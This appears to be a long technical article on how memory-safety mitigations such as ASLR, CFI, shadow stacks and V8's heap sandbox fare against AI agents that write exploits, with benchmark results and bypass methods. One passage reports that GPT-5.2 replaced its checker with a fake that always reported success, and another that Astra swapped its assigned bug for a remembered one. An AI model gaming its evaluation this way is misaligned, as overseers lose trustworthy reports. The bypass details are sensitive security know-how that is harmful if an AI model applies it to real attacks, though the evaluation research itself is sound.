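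ExploitGym's survival rates need the same kind of correction. If Mythos Preview were as inconsistent as GPT-5.6, it would have repeated only about 31 of its 107 userspace exploits with mitigations off, so its 25 successes with them on would hardly be a drop. It was probably more consistent, because ExploitGym supplies source code and an input that triggers the bug. The drops for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 are too large to explain this way. At the same repeat rate, they would have repeated about 20 and 11 exploits with mitigations off, but they managed only 10 and 2 with mitigations on.

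### Where agents get stuck

Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama traced how far agents get before they fail in *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They tested two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.3, on 28 challenges from hacking contests. All the contests took place after the models' training data ended, so the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions. Each agent attacked the target over a network and had up to three 60-minute attempts per challenge.

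For each failed run, two experts read the logs and recorded the last stage the agent completed. The table shows the number of challenges in which an agent reached each stage at least once.

| Stage | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the bug | 27 | 26 |
| Triggered it | 26 | 26 |
| Leaked an address | 15 | 18 |
| Built a useful primitive | 12 | 19 |
| Solved the challenge | 11 | 16 |

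The biggest drop in agents' progress comes at the address leak. Once agents had a leak, they usually solved the challenge. Opus 4.6 solved 11 of the 15 challenges where it obtained one, and GPT-5.3 solved 16 of 18. Agents often tried to skip the leak and go straight from the bug to running code. In one challenge, GPT-5.3 gained control of a code pointer but had no valid address to put in it, because the program used PIE. It had to redesign the exploit and ran out of time.

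The drop varied widely by type of target. In the ten userspace challenges that didn't involve attacking the heap, each agent obtained a leak in nine. In the seven heap challenges, Opus 4.6 obtained a leak in one and GPT-5.3 in three. The rest of the drop came from the kernel, JavaScript engines and virtual machines. So the poster's main finding is weak evidence about simple stack bugs, where both agents nearly always found the addresses ASLR was hiding.

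ASLR may not be the main obstacle in the heap challenges, either. In one, triggering the bug also damaged the memory manager's records of free space. Opus 4.6 didn't detect this and kept repeating an approach that could no longer work. The same damage could have ruined the attack even with ASLR off. Fujiwara and colleagues didn't run the challenges without mitigations, so they can't separate the difficulty of bypassing ASLR from that of controlling a heap.

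The researchers gave the agents 120 minutes instead of 60 on the challenges they had failed. The number solved rose from 11 to 16 for Opus 4.6 and from 16 to 23 for GPT-5.3, though some of that improvement may come from having a second try rather than more time. For eight of the hardest challenges, the researchers also gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts. The success rate per attempt rose from 2 to 26 percent, and the agents solved five more challenges.

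Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have done worse on similar tests. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four such models each solved only one or two of 12 exploitation challenges with varied memory layouts, even with ten attempts at each. They often guessed when they could have used a debugger. Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, triggered the intended bug in 64 of CyberBinGym's 100 main tasks but exploited none of those bugs, even without the extra hardening.

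### Is ASLR still an effective barrier?

Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that ASLR and PIE remain effective barriers against AI agents. This is compatible with ExploitGym's 37 surviving exploits, because a mitigation can stop most attacks and still fail against some bugs. ASLR's protection varies especially widely from bug to bug. An attacker may have to guess only four bits if the bug lets them change two bytes of the right pointer, but 28 if it requires a complete address and the program leaks nothing. The surviving exploits show that agents can recognise and use some of the easier cases, but the 28-bit cases are still as hard as before.

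Failures to get past ASLR also differ between the two experiments. Contest organisers design their challenges to be solvable, usually with the mitigations on, so an agent that finds no way around ASLR has generally missed a solution that exists. More time and feedback helped, so on many of these challenges ASLR slowed agents but didn't stop them. ExploitGym uses real bugs, which aren't guaranteed to be exploitable under ASLR, so some of the exploits that disappeared when it was on may have no working version.

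Better agents should therefore weaken ASLR most where a leak or a partial overwrite is available but hard to find. The models on the poster are now several releases old, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better at developing exploits than even GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a model should miss fewer available leaks. If a program has no leak and the exploit needs a full address, the model will still have to guess 28 bits or find a second bug.

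## Control-flow integrity and shadow stacks

An attacker who has found the addresses that ASLR was hiding still has to redirect execution to one of them. Control-flow integrity (CFI) and shadow stacks restrict that step. Most forms don't depend on a secret, so a leak doesn't defeat them as it does ASLR or a stack canary.

CFI in compilers mostly protects indirect calls and jumps, which researchers call forward edges. Shadow stacks protect returns, or backward edges.

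### How a compiler decides which calls to allow

Suppose the photo server accepts several image formats and has a decoding function for each. When an image arrives, the server stores the address of the right decoder in a variable and later calls whatever address the variable holds. An attacker who can overwrite the variable chooses where that call goes.

Ideally, the compiler would work out every function the variable could legitimately hold and allow only those. *Automated CFI Policy Assessment with Reckon* (2018) explains that for compiled programs this problem is undecidable, meaning no procedure can solve it in every case. Defences therefore use approximations, such as the number of parameters a function takes or the class of a C++ object.

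Clang, a widely used C and C++ compiler, goes by a function's type, which consists of the types of its parameters and of the value it returns. Clang's *Control Flow Integrity Design Documentation* describes the procedure:

1. The compiler records the type of each function whose address the program might store in a variable.
2. The linker, which joins the compiled pieces into one program, groups these functions by type and builds a table for each group. Each entry is a short piece of code that jumps to one function.
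3. When the program asks for the address of one of these functions, it gets the address of the table entry instead.
4. Before each indirect call, the program checks that the stored address is an entry in the table for the type that the call expects. If it isn't, the program stops.

In Clang's example, each table entry takes up eight bytes. If a table starts at address $a$ and has $n$ entries, a pointer $p$ passes the check when

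$$0 \le p - a < 8n \quad \text{and} \quad p - a \text{ is a multiple of } 8$$

If the photo server has three decoders and their table starts at address 4000, the call can go to 4000, 4008 or 4016. The program stops if the variable holds 4004, which is in the middle of an entry, or 4024, which is past the end. An attacker who knows these addresses still can't make the call go anywhere except the three valid entries.

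C++ programs also make virtual calls, which use a pointer in the object to find a table of its class's functions. Clang checks that the table belongs to the class the call expects or to a class derived from it. If classes B and C both derive from A, a call that expects an A accepts all three tables, and a call that expects a B accepts only B's. According to Clang's user guide, *Control Flow Integrity*, protecting virtual calls made Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, up to 15 percent larger and slowed it by less than 1 percent on one benchmark.

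### Why the size of the permitted set matters

CFI still lets an attacker redirect control flow to any target the check allows. Researchers call each set of interchangeable targets an equivalence class. *DeepCheck* (2019) says that a coarse policy usually puts the targets of all indirect jumps and calls into a single class. If a program has 1,000 possible targets, an attacker who controls one call could reach all of them under such a policy. A type-based policy would limit the attacker to ten if only ten functions had the type that the call expects.

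*Control-Flow Integrity* (2016), a comparison of CFI implementations, counts the equivalence classes in a program, measures their sizes, and notes that a low median can hide very large classes. Suppose a CFI implementation groups a program's 1,000 functions by type, and 900 share one type while the other 100 each have their own. The median class has one member and the average has about ten, but an attacker who can choose which call to corrupt will look for one that allows 900 targets.

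Size is still only a rough measure, because the functions differ in what they can do. A set of two that includes a function for running system commands is more useful to an attacker than a set of 500 that only do arithmetic.

Developers can also make the sets larger. Some older C code calls functions through pointers of slightly the wrong type, which would trigger the check and stop the program. To keep such code working, Clang has an option that treats most pointer types as the same. Clang also lets developers exempt whole files from the check, but each exemption gives an attacker more possible targets.

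CFI is also limited because Clang adds checks only to code it compiles with CFI on, and programs usually rely on libraries that somebody else compiled. An experimental mode extends the checks across libraries, but it still doesn't check calls made by an unprotected library or calls from protected code into one. The C library, which nearly every C program uses, often has no CFI.

### Checks in the processor

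Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) has two parts, indirect branch tracking and a shadow stack. With indirect branch tracking, an indirect call or jump must land on a marker instruction, or the processor raises an error. The compiler puts a marker at the start of each function that the program might call indirectly. Arm's branch target identification (BTI) works similarly.

Both features are coarse policies because they allow a call to any marked function, whether or not it is the right one. They still stop an attacker from jumping into the middle of a function, where many useful code fragments are.

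Arm's pointer authentication checks the pointer itself. The processor calculates a short signature from the address, a secret key and some context, such as the current position of the stack, and stores it in the unused top bits of the 64-bit pointer. Before the program uses the pointer, the processor recalculates the signature, and the program crashes if the two don't match. Programs can sign both return addresses and function pointers.

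Unlike the other checks, this one depends on a secret key, but the key is in processor registers that an ordinary program cannot read, so a bug that reveals the program's memory doesn't reveal the key. An attacker can guess a signature instead. If the signature has 16 bits, one guess in 65,536 succeeds, so guessing is practical only if the program keeps restarting with the same key. An attacker may also be able to copy a pointer that the program has already signed and use it somewhere else with the same context.

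### Shadow stacks

A shadow stack allows each return only one target, because the processor compares the return address with a copy it saved when the function was called. Ordinary instructions can't write to that copy, so even an attacker who can write anywhere in the program's normal memory can't change it.

This makes a shadow stack a hard barrier to forged return addresses, and so to return-oriented programming, even if the attacker knows every address in the program. But the processor checks only returns, so a corrupted function pointer can still send a call to the wrong function, which then returns normally.

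Manufacturers and developers have adopted these protections unevenly:

| Protection | What it allows | Examples of use by default |
|---|---|---|
| Clang's type-based CFI | Calls to functions of the expected type | Chrome on Linux, parts of Android |
| Intel indirect branch tracking | Calls and jumps to any marked location | Linux kernel |
| Arm BTI | Calls and jumps to any marked location | Fedora Linux on Arm |
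| Arm pointer authentication | Use of pointers with a valid signature | Apple's own system software |
| Shadow stack | Returns to the one recorded address | Chrome on Windows |

The hardware features also need a recent enough processor. Most ordinary Linux programs don't have type-based CFI, because developers must turn it on when they compile. Linux has supported shadow stacks for ordinary programs since 2023, but a program gets one only if it and the system's C library are both set up to use shadow stacks.

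### Attacks that follow the permitted paths

CFI restricts where a program goes next, but it doesn't check the data the program uses there. Two academic papers showed how much an attacker can do without breaking CFI's restrictions.

In *Control-Flow Bending*, Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015) assumed a CFI policy stricter than any practical one, under which each call could reach only the functions it might legitimately need. Many parts of a program may legitimately call a memory-copying function, however, and an attacker who controls the arguments decides what it copies and where. The researchers showed that calls to standard library functions were enough to carry out arbitrary computation on the program's memory. Powerful attacks remained possible in five of the six programs they examined. They also argued that the usual measures of CFI, including the number of permitted targets, don't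 show how much an attacker can still do.

In *Data-Oriented Programming* (2016), Hu, Shinde and colleagues went further with attacks that leave the program's control flow unchanged, so CFI and shadow stacks have nothing to detect. For example, the photo server might have a loop that adds the size of each picture to a running total. An attacker who can change which two numbers the loop adds each time can use it to add any numbers they choose. Other ordinary instructions can let the attacker copy or compare values. Hu and colleagues found enough of these building blocks for arbitrary computation in eight of nine real programs, and confirmed that they could build such attacks in two.

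These attacks require a bug that allows repeated, controlled changes to memory, along with a suitable loop and variables that the bug can reach. Even an attacker who can perform any computation by changing a program's data may not be able to open a network connection or start another program if the original program never does so. But finding usable variables takes long, careful reading of code, which is less of a burden for an AI agent than for a person.

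### Heelan's QuickJS experiment

In January 2026, Heelan tested AI agents against both CFI and a shadow stack. The target was a zero-day in QuickJS, an interpreter of about 74,000 lines of C. An agent Heelan built on Claude Opus 4.5 had found the bug, so the models had no public exploit to copy.

The bug was a use-after-free. According to *Anamnesis*, Heelan's technical account of the experiment, it gave the attacker some control over what the program wrote and where. This is a strong starting point because an attacker can build further primitives from such a write.

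Heelan gave the agents a bug report, an input that triggered the bug, a debugger and other standard Linux tools. He gave them no advice on how to write exploits or bypass particular mitigations. He tested agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, usually with ten runs per model in each scenario. Each run could use up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

ASLR, PIE and non-executable memory were on throughout, and Heelan added other protections or changed the goal. RELRO was only partial in the first scenario, so the program's table of library addresses stayed writable. The sandbox stopped the program from starting other programs. Heelan's blog post refers to six scenarios, while *Anamnesis* lists seven configurations:

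| Added protections | Goal | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial RELRO | Open a command shell | Solved | Solved |
| Full RELRO | Open a command shell | Solved | Solved |
| Full RELRO, CFI | Open a command shell | Solved | Solved |
| Full RELRO, CFI, shadow stack | Open a command shell | Solved | Solved |
| Full RELRO, CFI, shadow stack, sandbox | Write a file | Not run | Solved |
| Full RELRO, sandbox | Contact a server and write the file it sends | Solved | Solved |
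| Full RELRO, sandbox, no fixed offsets | Contact a server and write the file it sends | Not solved | Solved |

In the last configuration, the exploit could not contain offsets measured in advance on the agent's own copy of the software. It had to find everything it needed at runtime so that it would work on other versions.

According to Heelan's blog post, Opus 4.5 solved all but two of the scenarios. It failed one, and Heelan never ran it on the other, which combined CFI, a shadow stack and a sandbox, because it had struggled with similar tasks and he wanted to spend the money on the model more likely to succeed.

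For that configuration he doubled GPT-5.2's budget to 60 million tokens and raised its reasoning setting. The successful run used 50 million tokens, took just over three hours and cost about $50. Four agents worked in parallel, so the total cost of getting one exploit was closer to $150. Most of the other tasks took the agents less than an hour. GPT-5.2 produced the fastest exploit in the first configuration, using about 30 minutes and 6 million tokens. At the same price per token as the $50 run, that would cost about $6.

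Heelan checked each exploit with an automated program, which used Opus 4.5 to inspect the exploit for banned fixed offsets. In one run, GPT-5.2 tried to cheat by replacing the software that contacted Opus with a fake version that always reported success.

### How the agents got past CFI

The agents didn't defeat the CFI check itself. *Anamnesis* describes three known gaps that they used:

- **Unprotected libraries.** Heelan compiled QuickJS with CFI but used an ordinary C library without it, and the agents corrupted function pointers there.
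- **Functions of the same type.** Many of QuickJS's internal functions have identical types, so the check allowed a call meant for one to reach another.
- **Return addresses.** Clang's CFI doesn't check returns, so the agents could overwrite return addresses on the stack.

The shadow stack closed the third gap. Opus 4.5 had relied on return addresses in the configuration with CFI alone, and GPT-5.2 had sometimes used them too. When Heelan turned the shadow stack on, both models switched to the other two gaps and still succeeded.

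In the hardest configuration, Heelan also removed the parts of QuickJS that give scripts access to files and the operating system, which left fewer useful functions for a redirected call to reach. GPT-5.2 instead used unprotected pointers in the C library to call several existing functions in sequence. Heelan hadn't seen this approach before and couldn't find it described online, though he suspects some professional exploit developers know it.

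The C library has a weaker protection for some of these pointers, which scrambles them with a secret value kept in the program's memory. The agents could read memory, so they could find the secret and scramble their own pointers to match. This method wouldn't work against Arm's pointer authentication, which keeps its key out of the program's reach, but Heelan's experiment didn't test that protection.

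In the hardest configuration, GPT-5.2 used a gap that a defender could have closed with existing technology, by compiling the C library with CFI as well. GPT-5.2 might then have found another route, perhaps by changing only data. The experiment doesn't show how the agents would have done against a system with CFI throughout.

### What the experiment shows about cost

The results show that an AI agent can bypass CFI and a shadow stack together on at least one real bug, at modest cost. They give far less information about how much each protection slows an agent.

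The main problem is that "solved" means at least one success, however many runs failed. If an agent succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its runs, the chance that it solves a scenario in ten runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^{10}$$

An agent that succeeds in 90 percent of runs is almost certain to solve the scenario at least once in ten runs. If a mitigation cut its success rate to 20 percent, it would still have an 89 percent chance of doing so. A protection could therefore block most attempts without changing the results in the table. The single failure is also uncertain. Opus 4.5 failed all ten runs with fixed offsets forbidden, but the 95 percent range for its true success rate is 0 to 28 percent. Heelan says that ten runs are too few for firm conclusions about which model is better.

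The total of more than 40 exploits gives a rough idea of the overall success rate. Each of the two models had ten runs in each of the first four configurations, for a total of 80. In the last three, Heelan stopped running a model's agents once one had succeeded, so nearly all of the exploits must have come from those 80 runs. If each successful run produced one exploit, about half of the runs succeeded. That average doesn't show whether the success rate was steady or fell sharply when CFI was enabled. *Anamnesis* includes the records of individual runs, which other researchers could use to compare the configurations.

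The hardest exploit used about eight times as many tokens as the fastest one and took about six times as long. This suggests that CFI and the shadow stack slowed exploitation, but the difference can't be attributed to them alone. Heelan also changed the goal, the reasoning setting and the features available in QuickJS, and the figures for the fastest exploit come from the quickest of several successes, while those for the hardest come from a single success.

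The choice of target also helped the agents. QuickJS runs JavaScript, so an exploit could use leaked addresses immediately. Its bug gave the agents a strong primitive, which they used to gain the ability to read and change the program's memory at will. CFI and shadow stacks take effect only after an attacker has that ability. If a bug lets the attacker write just a few bytes, or the program processes a single file and exits, the agent may fail before it needs to bypass CFI. Heelan also notes that the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as large and as complex as QuickJS.

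In one respect, though, the test was harder than many real attacks, because most ordinary Linux programs have neither type-based CFI nor a working shadow stack.

No human expert attempted the same tasks. heise online's *AI and Security*, a commentary on the experiment, estimates that the tasks would normally require at least one experienced specialist and preferably a team. That may be right, but without a measured human time, Heelan's results can't show whether CFI adds less work for an agent than for a human.

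### Evidence from other tests

The larger benchmarks don't fill this gap. ExploitGym has no option to turn either protection on or off. Wang and colleagues could add one for CFI by recompiling the same programs, although Clang's version requires the whole program to be built in a particular way.

The two exploits that survived the hardening test by Wijayadi and colleagues didn't overwrite return addresses, so a shadow stack might have made no difference. Type-based CFI might have blocked them if they relied on calls to functions of the wrong type, provided it covered the code that made those calls.

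A clearer test would run the same agent on the same bugs with neither CFI nor the shadow stack, with each alone, and with both. Every run would have the same goal and budget and would continue after the first success, so that researchers could compare success rates and costs. Compiling the C library with CFI in some runs would show how much of the agents' success depends on incomplete coverage.

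## The sandbox inside Chrome's JavaScript engine

The V8 heap sandbox takes effect earlier in an attack than CFI or a shadow stack. It is built on the assumption that attackers will corrupt JavaScript objects, and is meant to stop them from reaching anything else. V8 is an attractive target because it runs code from every website a Chrome user visits. Cheng and colleagues compare taking over the whole V8 process to taking control of an entire browser tab. A process sandbox still surrounds the V8 process.

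### Why the compiler creates memory bugs

V8 starts by interpreting a page's JavaScript, which is slow. When a function runs often, a just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates it into machine code while the page is open. To make that code fast, the compiler relies on how the function has behaved so far and leaves out checks that appear unnecessary.

Suppose an attacker writes a script that adds up the widths of the pictures in a list. The list has only ever held pictures, so the compiler produces machine code that reads each width from a fixed position in the object. The script also calls another function halfway through. The compiler concludes that this function can't change the list, so the machine code doesn't check the list again afterwards. If the compiler is wrong, the function can replace the pictures with other objects, and the machine code will read "widths" from objects that have none,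 which is called a type confusion.

Writing the compiler in a memory-safe language such as Rust wouldn't prevent this. Rust checks how the compiler uses its own memory, and the compiler used that memory correctly here. Its mistake was to analyze a JavaScript program incorrectly and leave a necessary check out of the machine code. A rewrite would remove many ordinary overflows and use-after-frees from the rest of V8, but the safety of the generated code would still depend on the compiler's analysis being correct.

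These bugs can also be hard to notice. Lee and Brumley found that JIT bugs rarely crash V8, because the compiler simply produces the wrong code. The usual detection tools look for illegal memory access, so they can miss these bugs.

### How the heap sandbox works

When V8 starts, it reserves a region of addresses, one terabyte on ordinary 64-bit computers, for JavaScript objects and the data buffers that scripts use. Reserving addresses doesn't use physical memory, so the region can be far larger than the computer's memory.

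An object in the region often has to refer to something else in the region. Instead of a full address, it stores an offset, which is a distance from the start. If the region starts at address $B$ and the object stores offset $o$, V8 calculates the address as

$$a = B + o, \quad 0 \le o < 2^{40}$$

Since $2^{40}$ bytes is one terabyte, every possible offset leads to an address inside the region. An attacker who overwrites the offset can choose any address in the region but can't reach one outside it.

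Offsets don't work for things outside the region, such as the browser's own C++ objects. Wang and colleagues explain that the sandbox replaces the raw pointer to each of these with an index into a table. The table is also outside the region, and it holds each thing's real address and a tag for its type.

In the gallery, a picture object might need a decoder that belongs to the browser. Without the sandbox, the object would contain the decoder's address, and an attacker who changed it could make V8 use memory anywhere in the process. With the sandbox, the object contains a number such as 7, which V8 looks up in a table. If the attacker changes it to 12, V8 will detect the mismatch if entry 12 isn't a decoder. If entry 12 is another decoder, the attacker can make V8 use the wrong one, but this is much less useful than being able to choose any address.

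V8's developers designed the sandbox for an attacker who can already read and change everything inside the region, even while other parts of V8 are using it. They also assume that the attacker may be able to read memory outside the region, for example through side channels in the processor, so the sandbox doesn't rely on secret addresses. The sandbox fails if the attacker can corrupt memory outside the region. It doesn't stop the attacker from reading or changing data that the page's scripts keep inside the region, such as the text of an email.

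The sandbox's weak points are places where code outside it uses data from inside without checking it. For example, the browser's C++ code might read an image's height from inside the sandbox and use it to decide how much to write to a buffer outside. An attacker who changes the height could overflow the buffer without forging a pointer. V8's developers can fix each weak point by checking the value or moving it out of the sandbox, but they have to find it first, and V8 has millions of lines of code.

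The sandbox therefore combines a hard barrier with protection that depends on how much effort an attack takes. The offsets and the table are a hard barrier to forged pointers, because a 40-bit offset cannot point outside the region. Finding a gap in the sandbox takes effort, but a patient agent may be able to do it.

### Where agents stopped in ExploitBench

ExploitBench shows how many agents reach the sandbox and how many get out. To test whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, the scoring software puts a random number there and checks whether the exploit can return it. Lee and Brumley tested nine models in May 2026, with all of V8's usual mitigations on. In the main test, each model had three runs per bug and used the same simple agent software. For each level, the table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which a model demonstrated at least one capability at that level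 in any run.

| Model | Triggered the bug | Primitive inside the sandbox | Capability outside the sandbox | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
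| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview, the only model tested that wasn't publicly available, was also the only one to reach code execution in the main test. Opus 4.7 gained primitives inside the sandbox on 12 bugs but did not escape it on any of them. Together, the eight public models gained such primitives in 54 combinations of model and bug, and went further in two.

GPT-5.5 accounts for both, but Lee and Brumley are inconsistent about whether it really crossed the sandbox on two bugs or one. One bug was a type confusion in V8's support for WebAssembly (a compact code format that websites can use alongside JavaScript). With it, GPT-5.5 could read and write memory throughout the process and control execution. They don't say what it achieved on the other. Learning a single address outside the sandbox is enough to count in that column of the table, but V8's developers wouldn't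 consider that alone a sandbox failure.

GPT-5.5 reached code execution on the WebAssembly bug when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's command-line agent. No other public model reached code execution on any bug. A week later, Cheng and colleagues mentioned a model on the benchmark's public leaderboard that had done so on two bugs, also running in its developer's own software.

With extra help, GPT-5.5 made more progress inside the sandbox but rarely got out. In a second test, the agent software prompted models to keep going or submit what they had. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 gained primitives inside the sandbox on 22 bugs, up from 13, and in Codex it did so on 20. In each case, it showed a capability outside the sandbox on only one bug. Opus 4.7 still gained primitives on 12 bugs with the prompts and got out on one.

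The sandbox was a major obstacle for Mythos Preview too. In Lee and Brumley's table, Mythos Preview gained primitives inside the sandbox on 14 bugs but got no further, its largest drop from one level to the next. Lee and Brumley write that it showed no such boundary, but they base this on the 21 bugs where it got out. Of its 123 attempts, 99 gained a primitive inside the sandbox and 41 gained a capability outside it.

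Some of these agents may have been further from escaping than they appear in the table. A model counts as having a primitive inside the sandbox if it shows any one of four, the weakest of which only reveals where an object is in memory. An agent that can locate an object but can't change memory hasn't tested the sandbox. The type of bug also mattered. According to Lee and Brumley, several public models gained primitives on WebAssembly type confusions, where the relevant code is fairly self-contained, but none did on JIT bugs, which require an agent to follow a program through several stages of compilation.

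The paper also says that bug type made much less difference to Mythos Preview, but the evidence for this is thin. Six of Mythos Preview's 18 successes exploited WebAssembly type confusions, nine exploited older bugs that the paper doesn't break down by type, and three exploited what the paper calls JIT bugs. Of those three, one is in V8's interpreter and another is in a JavaScript language feature, not in a JIT compiler.

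Lee and Brumley argue that the public models were limited by reasoning ability rather than time, because they stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left. That seems plausible for models that stopped early but is less clear for stronger ones. Mythos Preview's successful sandbox escapes took 206 turns on average, with a standard deviation of 67, so the 300-turn limit may well have cut off some of its other runs.

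The sources also differ on who ran the tests. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and that Lee and Brumley verified the results and transcripts. The ExploitBench paper says that Anthropic provided credits to use its models but had no involvement in the measurements. Software does the scoring, so who ran the tests probably makes little difference to the numbers.

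### What happened when ExploitGym switched the sandbox on

ExploitGym, unlike ExploitBench, also tested agents without the sandbox. The table shows its results on 185 V8 bugs, where the mitigations are the heap sandbox and ASLR.

| Model | Solved, mitigations off | Solved again, mitigations on | Survival rate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 38 | 17 | 45% | 30–60% |
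| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 3 | 11% | 4–28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 0 | 0% | 0–20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0–56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0–66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0–66% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | – | – | – |

Mythos Preview solved 1.4 times as many V8 tasks as GPT-5.5 with mitigations off, and almost six times as many with them on. The two models' survival rates were much closer in ordinary userspace programs, at 23 and 14 percent. The difference in V8 fits the ExploitBench results, where Mythos Preview was also the only model that regularly escaped the sandbox.

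Part of the drop would have happened even without the mitigations, because agents can't always repeat a success. ExploitBench gives a rough idea of how consistent Mythos Preview is on V8. On the median bug it exploited, two of its three runs reached code execution. For either of those successful runs, one of the other two also succeeded, so the repeat rate is one half. At that rate, Mythos Preview would have repeated about 19 of its 38 ExploitGym successes with nothing changed, and it managed 17 with the mitigations on.

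That doesn't show that the mitigations had almost no effect on Mythos Preview, because ExploitBench ran with the sandbox on, and the model is probably more consistent when the sandbox is off and the task is easier. But its true survival rate could be well above 45 percent. For the other two models, the drop is too large for inconsistency to explain. At the same repeat rate, GPT-5.5 would have repeated 13 or 14 exploits but managed three, and GPT-5.4 would have repeated seven or eight but managed none.

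The agents that escaped the sandbox mostly seem to have used gaps that other people had already found. Wang and colleagues give two examples, both publicly described in 2024, in which V8 relied elsewhere on data stored inside the sandbox. The agents still had to recognise that the version of V8 they were attacking had such a gap and build an exploit for it. Heelan's agents had done much the same with CFI.

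Wang and colleagues describe one exploit by GPT-5.4 in detail. The bug was in Maglev, one of V8's JIT compilers, and Google's automated testing had reported it in October 2025, after the model's training data ended. GPT-5.4 received a short description and a five-line script that crashed only a debug build, a version for developers with extra internal checks. On the release build, which was the target, the script produced a harmless error message. Someone assessing the bug report might reasonably have thought it wasn't dangerous.

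With ASLR and the sandbox off, GPT-5.4 worked out what had misled the compiler, changed the script so that the release build accessed memory it shouldn't have, and eventually ran code of its choosing. It couldn't do this with both defences on, because ASLR made it impossible to calculate addresses reliably and the sandbox blocked a forged object. The exploit needed both the addresses and the object, so the case doesn't show whether either defence would have been enough alone.

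It does show that JIT bugs were not entirely beyond public models. In ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 gained no primitives on them, even though it is newer than GPT-5.4 and generally better at exploitation. One possible reason for the difference is that ExploitGym gave GPT-5.4 a script that triggered the bug, so it could skip a difficult first step.

### Why the two benchmarks give such different scores

With mitigations on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 V8 bugs in ExploitBench (44 percent) but only 17 of 185 in ExploitGym (9 percent). These results don't conflict, because Wang and colleagues turned the mitigations on only for the 38 ExploitGym tasks that the model had already solved without them. The model never attempted the other 147 with mitigations on, and it might have solved a few on a second try. It solved 45 percent of the 38, but the similarity to ExploitBench's 44 percent is a coincidence,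 because the ExploitBench figure is a share of all the bugs in the benchmark, not just those the model had already exploited.

ExploitBench and ExploitGym also use different bugs. ExploitBench's bugs come from a tracker of V8 exploits, according to Cheng and colleagues. Lee and Brumley say each one qualifies for a $10,000 reward that Google pays for the first working exploit against a V8 version in use. Many of the bugs in ExploitGym come from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated testing system. Wang and colleagues found that agents succeeded more often on bugs that people had reported, which tend to be more serious.

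ExploitBench also allowed more attempts and, in practice, more time. ExploitGym allowed one attempt and, in its main runs, two hours. If Mythos Preview succeeded in two-thirds of its ExploitBench runs on the 18 bugs it exploited, a single run per bug would have produced about 12 successes instead of 18. It took an average of about two hours and five minutes just to gain its first capability outside the sandbox, in the runs where it gained one, so many of those runs would have failed under a two-hour limit.

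The difference in what agents were given probably matters less than it first appears. ExploitBench gave them the patch but no input that triggers the bug, while ExploitGym gave them a triggering input but not the patch. However, V8's developers often include a test that triggers the bug in the patch itself, so ExploitBench's agents could often read one. For the ClusterFuzz bugs, ExploitGym took its triggering inputs from the same kind of test. ExploitBench's agents also had the advantage of seeing which code the developers had changed, and they could use the scoring software at any time to check which capabilities they had demonstrated.

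ExploitBench was stricter about what an exploit had to do. Its final capability required the exploit to run low-level code that made a particular request to the operating system, and to succeed in all three randomised test rounds. ExploitGym accepted any exploit that started a program holding the secret flag, but it was stricter about which bug the exploit used.

### GPT-6 Astra's perfect score

By September 2026, the public part of the May results was badly out of date. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested. Under the scoring rules, that score means Astra reached code execution on each of the 41 bugs at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 70 percent, both including partial credit. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards in the public version of Astra,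 which refuses to write exploits.

OpenAI warns that Astra's training data may have included information about these bugs, which may have inflated the perfect score. Lee and Brumley had pointed out that a published exploit copied with its fixed addresses would fail the scoring. In their main test, 429 submissions contained such addresses, and none earned credit for using them. But a model that remembers how an exploit works can calculate the addresses itself, and Lee and Brumley did see models recalling general techniques.

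Another weakness of ExploitBench is that it runs each bug in the version of V8 from just before its fix, which also contains other bugs that people have since found and published. In the case OpenAI describes, Astra gave up on the assigned bug and exploited another one that it remembered. The assigned bug has an official identifier from 2023 and the remembered bug has one from 2024, so the target was missing both fixes.

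The sandbox's developers have kept closing gaps, but a 2024 version of V8 still has the ones that existed then, including some that are now well known. OpenAI notes that the tests keep V8's ordinary protections only where the old version supports them. Astra's perfect score therefore includes successes against old versions of the sandbox and doesn't show how well the current one resists attack.

### The bugs from summer 2026

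OpenAI built its newer version of ExploitBench to reduce these problems. The benchmark's 20 V8 vulnerabilities became public after Astra's training data ended, and they affect 13 stable releases of Chrome. It tests whether an agent can exploit the assigned bug to gain code execution in V8 and in official Chrome releases for Linux.

According to OpenAI, Astra scored 39.0 percent, while Sol scored 5.5 percent under the 300-turn limit and 11.5 percent with fewer limits. Astra's score was about seven times Sol's first score and about three and a half times its second. The second comparison is fairer to Sol, but OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra ran under the 300-turn limit or whether it would also have scored higher without it.

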